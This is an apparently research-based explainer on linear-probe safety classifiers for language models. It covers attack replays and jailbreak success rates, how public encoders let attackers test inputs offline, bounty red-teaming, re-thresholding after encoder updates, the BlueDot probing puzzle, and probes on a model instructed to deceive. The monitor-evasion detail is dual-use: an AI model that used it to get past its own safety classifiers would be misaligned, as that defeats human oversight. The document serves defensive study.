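The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. It flagged 19.3% of harmless sessions from the security company Gray Swan, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. On single requests without a long session around them, three language models did slightly better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

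Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that Gray Swan's automated attacker had made on Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the 0.56% figure is weak evidence of how the probe would perform against attackers who can adapt to it. Even without adaptation, at least one unflagged attack succeeded for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

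### Public encoders and second classifiers

An attacker with a copy of the encoder can compute embeddings privately. If the head is also public, as with Stable Diffusion's filter and LAION's detector, the attacker can test any number of inputs before submitting one, and the operator sees none of the failed attempts. Keeping the head secret only partly protects the classifier, because an attacker may be able to train a similar head on public data. A head with few parameters also relies on a limited set of patterns in the embedding, which makes its mistakes easier to find and reuse.

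Anthropic and Google keep Claude's and Gemini's activations on their own servers, so outsiders can see whether a request succeeds but not the score the probe gives it. The company can also notice repeated attempts and close the account. These barriers slow attackers but don't make the probe more accurate. McKenzie and colleagues note that linear probes are vulnerable to targeted attacks, many of which require access to the model's internals, and conclude that relying on a single probe for critical decisions is risky.

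A second classifier helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks and the system blocks anything either one flags. The system still misses 10% if they miss the same attacks, but 1% if their errors are independent.

Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though all three had similar training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe alone. Averaging its scores with the Haiku classifier's reduced that rate, and by more than averaging two separate classifiers did. The researchers chose the averaging weights using the test data, which makes the result slightly optimistic, but equal weights worked almost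 as well.

This benefit depends on the first stage passing the attack on, which the word-frequency classifiers of Majhi and colleagues often failed to do. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold. In a hypothetical example, the probe scores an attack at −0.5, the second classifier scores it at 3, and the system flags final scores above 0. Anthropic's formula gives a final score of 1.1, so the system flags the attack. But if the probe passes on only inputs that score above 0, the attack never reaches the second classifier.

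### What outside testers add

Anthropic and Google each tested their own systems against attacks and traffic they chose, so the results do not show which system is more robust. Anthropic counts successful techniques per thousand attempts to obtain weapons information, while Google measures the share of cyberattack prompts that its probes miss. An outside tester could compare the systems by running the same attacks on both, with the same limit on false positives.

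Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without the probe, and none found a technique that worked on all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. So although the bounty tests of the newer system found no universal jailbreak, a better-equipped attacker might still find one.

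Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, tested the company's systems at several stages of development. Anthropic writes that governments have particular knowledge of national security subjects such as cybersecurity.

Outside testers could also grade the answers independently. In Anthropic's bounty tests, language models graded whether an answer was detailed enough to count as harmful, using criteria that other language models had written. An attack's success depends partly on how useful the answers are, because getting past a filter can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack on the earlier classifiers and to 49% with another.

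During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifiers worked correctly. An outside audit would therefore need access to the complete service that users interact with, as well as the probe and its scores.

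## What happens to the head when the encoder changes

A classifier can also stop working without an attack. Companies regularly replace, fine-tune or compress the embedding model but leave the head and its threshold unchanged. The damage depends on how the embeddings move relative to the few directions the head uses.

### Why a head is tied to its encoder

In the worked example at the start, a head with w = (3, −1, 0.5) and b = −1 flagged an input at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and passed one at (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose a new encoder holds the same information but swaps the first two coordinates. The old head now passes the first input and flags the second.

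Such a change can happen inside a language model without affecting its output. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that two models can produce identical scores for every possible next token even though their final-layer activations h and h′ differ by

h′ = Ah + c

where A is any invertible matrix and c any fixed vector. The second model's output weights compensate for the difference. A probe does not, so a probe with weights w on the first model needs the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw, and a new constant, on the second. The proof covers only the final layer and does not show how often real updates do this, but it rules out any general guarantee that an old head will keep working.

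Google's *Embeddings* documentation describes the embedding spaces of gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 as incompatible and tells customers to embed all their data again. Both models produce 3,072 numbers by default, so a head built for the older model would run on the newer one without an error, but its scores would probably be meaningless.

Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so the new embedding is often the old one plus a limited change e. The new score is

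w·(z + e) + b = (w·z + b) + w·e

The score changes by w·e, and the decision flips if this moves the score across the threshold. In the worked example, the probability threshold of 0.6 corresponds to a raw score of 0.405, so the flagged input, with a raw score of 0.8, is 0.395 above it. The change e = (−0.1, 0.15, 0) lowers the score by 0.45, which flips the decision. The longer change (0.1, 0.3, 0) leaves the score unchanged because its two contributions cancel.

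If w·e is the same for every input, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but many inputs may cross the threshold together. If w·e varies at random from input to input, the ranking gets worse too.

### A reported collapse at one degree

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo and colleagues simulated encoder updates by altering the embeddings. They embedded 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, with two Qwen language models and scaled each embedding to length 1. They then trained a logistic regression on the original embeddings and tested it on the altered ones. At a drift setting of 0.02, which they equate with a rotation of about 1°, AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50. At settings below 0.01, AUROC fell by less than 5%.

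The head's mean confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted label, fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. An operator who monitored average confidence might not notice the failure.

The formula for the score explains how this can happen. Random changes move scores across the threshold without clustering them near it. Suppose a toxic comment has a raw score of 3, which means a 95% probability of toxicity. If the update lowers the score by 5, to −2, the head now classifies the comment as harmless with 88% confidence.

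The claim about one degree does not survive a reading of the appendix, which defines three kinds of simulated drift. Random noise adds an independent error to every coordinate, with a standard deviation equal to the drift setting σ. With 896 coordinates, the total change has a length of about

σ√896 = 0.02 × 29.9 ≈ 0.60

In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle is arctan(0.60), or about 31°. A fixed shift adds the same vector of length σ to every embedding, and only a fixed shift matches the stated 1°. The table compares both with the third kind of change, an approximate rotation.

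| Simulated drift | Total change at 0.02 | Angle at 0.02 | Angle at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.60 | 31° | 77° |
| Fixed shift | 0.02 | 1° | 9° |
| Rotation | 0.03 | 2° | 14° |

Sahoo and colleagues report that all three reduced AUROC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest setting. This is surprising because the changes differ so much in size, and the result for the fixed shift is hard to reconcile with the formula. The shift moves every score by the same amount, and rescaling the embeddings to length 1 afterwards alters this only slightly, so AUROC should barely change. Perhaps the code doesn't follow the formula, or perhaps it computes AUROC from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, which would give 0.50 once every comment fell on the same side of the threshold.

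The collapse under random noise is more plausible because the classifier divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The typical coordinate of a length-1 embedding is 1/√896 = 0.033, and the differences between texts are smaller still if all the embeddings share a large common part. Noise of 0.02 could then be as large as the differences the head relies on. This is a better explanation than the one in the appendix, which calculates a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 and treats anything below about 3 as guessing. If the scores of toxic and harmless comments each follow a normal distribution, noise at that ratio would lower an AUROC of 0.85 only to about 0.80.

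Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic text harder to separate from harmless text. But the base model has 0.6 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned one has 4 billion, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tuning. They acknowledge that the drift they studied may not resemble real updates, and list the size of real drift as an open question.

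### How far real updates move the embeddings

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) provides some of the missing measurements. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families, using the harmful and harmless prompts of XSTest. He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a distilled version, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning generated by its larger model R1.

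In a preliminary run, the activations of the distilled models had average cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of the base models, or angles of 16° to 38°. A movement of 31° is therefore realistic for a heavy update, though the comparison is rough because a few very large coordinates can dominate such cosines. The run also included a version of each of the four base models trained further by reinforcement learning alone, and the activations of these versions had moved by only about 1°.

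The probes still worked on XSTest, where AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. A large movement does little damage if, unlike independent random noise, it preserves the differences between harmful and harmless prompts along w.

The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one did rotate, by 31° to 35° in the distilled models. If this rotation were the only change, and the two classes were equal round clouds, the probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation between them. AUROC depends on the separation d, measured in standard deviations, as

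AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rotation of 30° would thus lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The probes did slightly better than this model predicts, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation instead of 82% to 86%. Part of the rotation probably lies in directions that do not affect the score.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for probes that detect true statements. When applied to the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, probes trained on the base model were 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than probes trained on the tuned model on two of four datasets, and at most 0.2 points less accurate on the other two.

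Tsatsos's experiment also gives a fairer comparison of base and tuned models, because the two are the same size and from the same family. When each model had its own probe, the chat model's AUROC on XSTest was higher in all four families, by 0.016 to 0.052. This counts against the claim that instruction tuning generally makes harmful text harder to detect.

Other updates do more damage. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested fixed probes on two chat models after compression and after fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The 2,520 cases combine four detection tasks, six layers and five training samples per probe with up to twelve updates. In the table, a large drop is a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more.

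| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression (fewer bits per weight) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1,440 | about −0.04 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a compressed model | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The task mattered as much as the update. Probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, probes for harmful requests in 36%, and probes trained on XSTest in only 8%. The two studies therefore broadly agree on XSTest, the dataset they share, but the good results there may not carry over to other tasks. Duan's percentages are less precise than 2,520 cases would suggest, because many cases share a model, an update and test data.

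### A stable ranking with a moving threshold

AUROC can miss the most common kind of damage, a change in the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim tested 16 real updates between public versions of language models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old version, then left the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, which made 18 comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of these and fell by at least half in one.

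In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For a service with a million harmless prompts a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 comparisons, and every probe would have passed Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC.

A uniform shift in the scores could produce this pattern. If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed, a threshold that 1% of them exceed is 2.3 standard deviations above their mean. If every score rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.0 standard deviation above the new mean, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The spread of the scores can also change. Shire and Kim predicted the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 further cases, using only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores after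 the update.

Tsatsos's probes have the same problem on prompts that sound harmful but are not. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones, although AUROC on the same test set changed by at most 0.042.

### Repairing the classifier

The easiest repair is to set a new threshold. The operator runs a stored sample of harmless prompts through the new encoder and picks the score that 1% of them exceed. This needs no new labels, and in the first nine comparisons by Shire and Kim it brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Changing the threshold does not fix the head's ranking of prompts if the new encoder has made it worse.

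The stored sample also has to be clean. In one test, Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a 1,000-prompt sample with harmful prompts that scored very high. The new threshold rose so far that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Refitting the head repairs the ranking as well. In a sample of 42 cases, Duan found that refitting recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information had mostly survived the update and the old head was using the wrong direction in the embedding space. An operator who has kept the labelled texts can embed them again with the new encoder and train a new head on the existing labels. An operator who deletes the originals, as Hive does with the images it screens, cannot do this.

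Operators can also keep the old head and map the new embeddings back onto the old ones. They run the same unlabelled texts through both encoders and choose a matrix A and a vector c that minimise

Σᵢ |Axᵢ′ + c − xᵢ|²

where xᵢ′ is the new embedding of text i and xᵢ the old one. For a linear head, w·(Ax′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·x′ + (w·c + b), so the map in effect produces a new linear head with the weights Aᵀw. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used this kind of map between two models of different sizes from the Pythia family. A probe trained on the smaller model was about as accurate on the larger one as a probe trained there.

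Duan reports that mapping repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The criterion was lenient, requiring a head to regain only half of the lost AUROC, but the average results were much better. For personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Shire and Kim found that mapping preserved AUROC but often left the false-positive rate wrong. With one common way of fitting the map, the rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. A mapped head therefore also needs a new threshold.

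Evidence from search engines, which also depend on stored embeddings, suggests that maps work less well between unrelated encoders. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) reports that maps retained 95% to 99% of the new encoder's search performance on text. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is fairer to compare maps with keeping the old encoder. On 14 of 15 pairs of encoders, every map tested did worse than the old encoder alone. The exception was a pair of models from the Qwen family, where the gain was too small to matter.

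Mapping may still work for classifiers despite these results, because search depends on the distances between a query and many documents, while a linear head needs the mapping to preserve only one direction. But the results are a reason to test a mapped head before using it, especially when the new encoder comes from a different family. Developers can also train a new encoder to stay compatible with the old one, as *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020) proposed for images, but most owners of a small head can't influence how the encoder is trained.

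### What to test at every update

An operator can keep the old encoder running until the head has passed its tests on the new one. Customers of a hosted encoder can do this only until the provider retires the old version. The first test is to run stored harmless prompts through the new encoder and the head. A check by Shire and Kim, based on the mean and spread of the prompts' scores, caught 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC caught 2%. Shire and Kim's check also correctly cleared 90% of the other cases.

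Harmless prompts alone cannot show whether the classifier now misses more attacks. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and tries to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of three categories, detection fell in three of five runs without triggering either check. A labelled set of harmful prompts from all three categories revealed the problem each time, although they added that test only after seeing the other results. The overall true-positive rate could obscure a loss in one category, so the test set needs enough examples of each.

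The size of the fixed prompt set limits which changes the operator can detect. Ten false positives among 1,000 harmless prompts give an estimated rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With a set that size, the operator could notice a rise to 15%, but not one to 1.5%. A fixed set also measures the change between two encoder versions better than it predicts error rates on live traffic. When Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of those in another benchmark, without any change of model.

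## A planted hidden feature: the BlueDot puzzle

Auditors can seldom check their conclusions about a classifier, because nobody knows in advance what its head has learned. *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 exercise from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, has a known answer. BlueDot trained a small classifier to detect eight properties of short texts. It told entrants that one layer of the head represents seven of the properties linearly and one in some other way, and asked them to identify the exception and explain how the layer represents it. BlueDot lists about 150 correct submissions, and several entrants have published their solutions.

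The encoder is a frozen MiniLM, a small public model that turns each text into 384 numbers. The head is a five-layer network with a separate yes-or-no output for each of eight properties: the text's sentiment, whether it is a question, and whether it mentions a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part. "Should I eat pizza?" counts as both a question and a mention of food. The puzzle concerns a hidden layer of 64 numbers, which BlueDot calls layer L. The odd property is "country".

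A real safety filter could have the same structure, with "harmful" in place of "country" and the topic of a request in place of "food". A linear probe on that layer would then do no better than guessing, and an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the layer contained no information about harm. How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Schwarz's matched pairs gave evidence against such a structure for harmful requests, but Schröder and colleagues found that a nonlinear head detected identity groups moderately better than a linear one on Civil Comments.

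### A property that linear probes miss

For each property, one entrant trained two probes, a logistic regression and a small network with one hidden layer, on the output of layer L.

| Property | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.487 | 0.987 |
| Food | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Sentiment | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| The other five | 0.997–1.000 | 0.997–1.000 |

These 64 numbers must contain information about country, because the later layers of the head receive nothing else and the head still detects country with about 96% accuracy. The linear result alone doesn't establish this, since it is also consistent with the layer having discarded the information. An auditor probing an encoder for a property that no existing head detects lacks this evidence and has to rely on the nonlinear probe.

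*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear probe can score well by exploiting noise, even when the activations contain no information about the property. One safeguard is to train the same probe on shuffled labels, as *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) does, because a high score on those labels would come from the probe's flexibility. Another safeguard is to test the probe on texts it was not trained on. In the puzzle, a nonlinear probe reached 96% accuracy on such texts.

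### One axis, two properties

The entrant who made this comparison first checked whether country was simply a combination of two other properties, such as "food or person, but not both". None of 63 combinations matched the country label more than 51.2% of the time. The next step was a quadratic probe, which adds squares and products of the coordinates to the linear score:

score(x) = xᵀAx + w·x + b

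Here x is the text's position along the eight directions in which the layer's output varies most, and A is a matrix of fitted weights. This probe had an AUROC of 0.973. Each eigenvector of A is an axis along which squared distance raises or lowers the score, and its eigenvalue gives the strength of the effect. One axis had a much stronger effect than the others, with an eigenvalue of −8.47 compared with −2.58 for the next. The score therefore falls quickly as a text moves in either direction from the middle of that axis.

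The dominant axis was close to the direction a linear probe uses for food (cosine similarity 0.87). Squared distance along the food direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.976 for country. According to this solution, which side of the middle a text falls on shows whether it mentions food, and its distance from the middle shows whether it mentions a country.

Another published solution describes the rule as an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. In that solution, flipping the sign of the position along an axis for texts that don't mention food raised a linear probe's accuracy on country from 43% to 93%.

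An example with four texts shows that the two descriptions are equivalent. Let x be a text's position on the axis and s its food sign.

| Food | Country | x | Distance from 0 | s | s·x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −3 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| no | yes | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A number's distance from 0 equals the number times its sign. Here the sign of x is the food sign s, so |x| = s·x for every text, and both rules report a country when this value is below 2.

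The exclusive-or combines a text's position with its food label. Without food, mentioning a country raises x from −3 to −1. With food, it lowers x from 3 to 1. If we call a text "high" when its x is the higher of the two values in its food group (−1 or 3), then a text mentions a country when exactly one of "high" and "food" is true. The 63 failed combinations don't contradict this, because they used the labels of other properties, while "high" describes the text's position. Country and food are independent in the data, with each of their four combinations covering about a quarter of the 1,500 texts.

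### Why no single direction works

The example is a case of conditional entanglement, since the effect of country on x reverses with food. By the result of Belrose and colleagues on equal averages, a logistic regression learns nothing from x, because the texts with a country average (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 and the texts without one average (−3 + 3)/2 = 0. (A cut-off set by hand at 2 would label three of the four texts correctly, but logistic regression does not find it, because the loss is lowest when the weight is zero.)

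Adding food as a separate coordinate does not help. With the score w₁x + w₂s + b, the texts with a country and the texts without one both average b for any weights. The answer depends on the combination, as it does with the paired rules and cases of Sadhu and colleagues, but a linear probe can only add separate scores.

Researchers also use "entanglement" for something milder. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), two features are entangled if their directions are not at right angles, so that changing one also changes the other. A linear probe can still detect one feature regardless of the other. Suppose food adds (1, 0) to an embedding and country adds (0.6, 0.8). A probe with weights (0, 1.25) gives 0 for food and 1 for country, so it detects country correctly whether or not the text mentions food.

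An auditor who suspects conditional entanglement can train separate linear probes on subsets of the data. In the example, a cut-off of −2 works for the texts without food and a cut-off of 2 for those with it. The auditor has to guess which property to divide the data by, but a quadratic probe avoids this. Operators could also use a quadratic probe in a filter. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) proposes safety monitors that add polynomial terms to a linear probe, though mainly so that the monitor can use more computation on difficult inputs.

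Conditional entanglement also arises without anyone planting it. Othello-GPT is a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could read the board position from its activations, while linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes did poorly because the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so the direction for "black" reverses every turn.

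Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that linear probes were 62% to 75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones, and 99% accurate at telling "mine" from "yours". They argue that a claim about linear representation has a clear meaning only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the property.

A similar redefinition works in the four-text example. The quantity x − 2s equals 1 for texts that mention exactly one of food and country, and −1 for the others. A linear probe with access to both x and s could therefore separate these two groups perfectly while failing to separate texts that mention country from texts that don't.

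### What the plane adds

A prize-winning solution describes the structure as a bullseye in a plane. Its author trained a nonlinear probe that first reduced the 64 numbers to a few. With one number, the probe was 94.7% accurate. A second number removed about half of the remaining errors, raising accuracy to 97.3%, as good as a probe on all 64.

In this plane, texts that mention a country lie near the centre and the others lie further out. A text's direction from the centre predicts food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but predicts country no better than guessing (46.3%). This result adds sentiment to the description.

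Suppose that the four kinds of text without a country lie at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), where the first coordinate depends on food and the second on sentiment. Mentioning a country moves each point towards the centre, to a third of its original distance, so (3, 1) moves to (1, 0.33). Each point moves in a different direction, so the effect of country on the vector depends on both food and sentiment. The food axis does so well by itself because the size of the first coordinate still separates the two classes: it is 3 without a country and 1 with one. The second coordinate helps when noise changes the first.

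The quadratic probe is consistent with this. Its second eigenvalue was also negative, which gives an ellipse around the centre rather than the strip between two parallel lines that a single axis would give.

The prize-winning solution also traces how the linear signal disappears. Layer L first computes 64 weighted sums and then replaces the negative ones with zero. Before the replacement, a linear probe can still read country, almost entirely from 53 sums that are negative for nearly every text. Those 53 alone give an accuracy of 98.1%, while the other 11 give 47.6%. Setting the 53 to zero removes the linear signal. The bullseye is present both before and after this step, and distance from its centre predicts country with 93.1% accuracy before and 94.8% after.

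A linear probe predicts country with 99% accuracy one layer earlier in the head, so the structure doesn't come from MiniLM. One layer later, a linear probe is 96% accurate. An auditor with access to every layer should therefore probe more than one before deciding that a property is missing. A customer of a hosted encoder, who receives only the final embedding, can't do this.

### Testing whether the head uses the structure

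These probes show what can be read from layer L, but the head might still get its answer from something else in the same 64 numbers. The prize-winning solution includes several tests of this on the head itself.

One test needs neither a probe nor labels. For each text, the author computed the gradient of the country output, which is the direction of change in the 64 numbers that would increase the output fastest. If the rest of the head computed a linear score w·z, the gradient would be w for every text. If the score instead fell with squared distance from a centre, −(a² + b²), the gradient would be (−2a, −2b), which points towards the centre and so varies between texts but stays in the plane. In the puzzle, 97.3% of the variation in the gradients lay in two dimensions. This is strong evidence that the head's output depends on a plane, but we would need the figure for the best single dimension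 to know how much the second one matters.

The head's plane and the probe's plane are much closer than two random planes would be, but they are not identical. Their overlap is 0.757, where identical planes score 1 and random planes score about 0.18. If the score is an average cosine, as the value for random planes suggests, the two planes are typically about 41° apart. The probe may therefore have missed part of what the head uses.

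The author also moved texts within the probe's plane, leaving the other 62 dimensions and the direction from the centre unchanged.

| Intervention | Effect on the country answer |
|---|---|
| Moving texts without a country inward | flipped in 82.1% of cases |
| Moving texts with a country outward | flipped in 99.2% of cases |
| Giving every text the same average position in the plane | accuracy fell to 50.1% |

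Moving texts in or out changed the other seven answers in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases, so the effect is specific to country. The mismatch between the two planes may explain why 18% of the inward moves failed, because the moves left the part of the signal outside the probe's plane unchanged.

Giving every text the same position in the plane shows that the head needs the plane to predict country, but the other 62 dimensions could still contain a trace of country that the head does not use. A new nonlinear probe trained on those dimensions would test for such a trace. The same intervention lowered accuracy on the other properties by at most about two percentage points, even though direction in the plane predicts food and sentiment almost perfectly. The layer must therefore also encode food and sentiment outside the plane.

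That second copy of food allows a test of how the head computes its answer. The distance rule and the exclusive-or rule agree on ordinary texts, but they predict different answers after some interventions. For example, the text at x = 3, which mentions food but no country, can be moved to −3 while its other copy of food stays the same. If the head multiplies x by that copy, the result changes from 3 to −3, which is below 2, and the head should now report a country. If the head measures distance, the result is still 3 and the answer should not change.

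When the author placed texts at positions all over the plane, the head reported a country only inside an ellipse around the centre, which supports the distance rule. The next layer's weights also support this rule. Its 16 most important units for country each respond on one side of a line across the plane, and these sides face outward in different directions. Their summed outputs approximate distance from the centre, much as max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals |x| on a single axis.

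### Distributed alignment search

The write-up of the exclusive-or solution reports a test of its rule using distributed alignment search, a general method for finding where a network stores a variable. In that test, swapping a single coordinate at layer L flipped the head's answer for country.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the rule the network follows and then takes two inputs, a base and a source. The method rotates the hidden vectors of both, copies one or more rotated coordinates from the source into the base, and rotates the result back:

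h′ = R⁻¹[(I − P)R h(base) + P R h(source)]

where R is the rotation and P selects the coordinates to copy. The network then finishes its computation from h′. Training adjusts R until the outputs match what the hypothesis predicts as often as possible. Geiger and colleagues call the share of matches interchange intervention accuracy. In the puzzle, the base might be the text at 3 and the source the text at 1. Copying x should make the head report a country for the base.

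The rotation is necessary because a variable may be spread over several units. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20°, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1), replacing the first input with 1 should change the output to "true". Copying the first hidden unit from a run with (1, 1) gives a sum of only 1.54, so the output is still "false". If the researcher undoes the rotation before copying and reapplies it afterwards, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true".

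A swap can create a vector that no real input would produce, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines. For instance, layer L never outputs a negative number, but an edited vector may contain some. The head's response to such a vector may be a poor guide to how the head normally works.

The other limit arises when a researcher suspects a nonlinear representation and replaces the rotation with a more flexible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In one of their experiments, such maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A claim about nonlinear structure is therefore more convincing when the map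 is simple, like squared distance along one axis, and when other evidence supports the claim, such as the gradients in the puzzle.

### A failed probe does not show absence

The puzzle clearly shows that information can be present in a representation even when a linear probe fails to find it. Entrants also trained their own classifiers with other representations that linear probes decode poorly.

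Larger models also contain examples that nobody planted. Lee and colleagues list several, including days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. A linear probe can still detect some groups of days, since a straight line can separate Monday to Thursday from the others, but no single line separates just Monday and Thursday from the rest.

Even a nonlinear probe can miss information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* examined 72 combinations of language model and task. For each one, the researchers added a vector to the model's activations to make it perform the task, and tried to read the answer from the activations. In five cases, only a nonlinear probe could recover the answer. In five others, no decoder they tried could, although the vector made the model answer correctly 46% to 90% of the time. The linear decoders relied on the model's own output weights, so an ordinary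 trained linear probe might have recovered some of these answers.

### A successful probe does not show use

In one entrant's work on the puzzle, the head barely used information that a probe could detect. The entrant trained a new head to store country in three reserved numbers at layer L. A simple rule applied to those numbers predicted country with an AUROC of 0.9998. But switching them between values typical of the two answers moved the head's raw country score by only 0.02, enough to change a probability of 50% to 50.5%, because the head was computing country from other numbers in the layer. After further training made the later layers respond to the reserved numbers, the same switch moved the score by 3.1, enough to change 50% to 96%.

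In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a partial mismatch of this kind in a language model. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively and studied a probe that reads truth from its activations. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by their effect on the model's "true" or "false" answer. Only 12 features were on both top-100 lists. Removing features on both lists flipped the model's answer for up to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones.

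The gap was much smaller in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. The rates were then 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe's own. So the features that mainly affected the probe also had some effect on the model, and an auditor could not have predicted the size of that effect from the probe's weights.

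*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found that probe accuracy did not indicate which vectors affected the answer of an image model that counts squares and rectangles. In the model's last layers, probes read the total count from the vectors at the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those vectors with ones from another picture did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate at the same positions, yet replacing a vector there could change the answer from one object to two. An auditor relying on probes alone would have picked the wrong layer as the source of the answer. The experiments used artificial pictures and 20 pairs of images, so they do not show how common such mismatches are.

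## Testing what a real safety classifier detects

A working safety filter has no known answer like the BlueDot puzzle's, so an auditor has to rely on indirect tests. The auditor can change only the harmful detail of an input and check whether the score changes, rebuild the head from parts that people can read, or remove the direction the head relies on and measure what stops working.

### Pictures that differ in one detail

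Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) made matched pairs of images for their benchmark *SafetyPairs*. They started from unsafe pictures in the LlavaGuard dataset, each with a written safety policy and an explanation of how the picture violates it. GPT-4o turned each explanation into a short instruction for the smallest change that would make the picture safe, such as replacing a child's cigarette with a pencil. An image-editing model then produced four versions. For each version, GPT-4o answered about five yes-or-no questions on whether the detail had changed and whether the rest had stayed the same. The questions concern visible objects, so this check doesn't depend on GPT-4o's idea of what is safe.

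The check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the remainder by hand. That left 1,510 pairs.

Some of the "safe" pictures in these pairs may still be unsafe. In one example from GPT-4o's instructions, a masked attacker corners a terrified man, and the edit replaces the attacker's knife with a baseball bat, even though the policy forbids pictures of people engaging in violence. The researchers say their manual check compared the picture with the edit instruction, so a picture like this would pass. A classifier that correctly flagged it would lose a point.

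Helbling and colleagues gave eight general models the policy and one picture at a time, and asked whether the picture was safe. The table shows results for four of them. The false-positive rates follow from the published accuracy and true-positive rates, because half the pictures in each set are unsafe.

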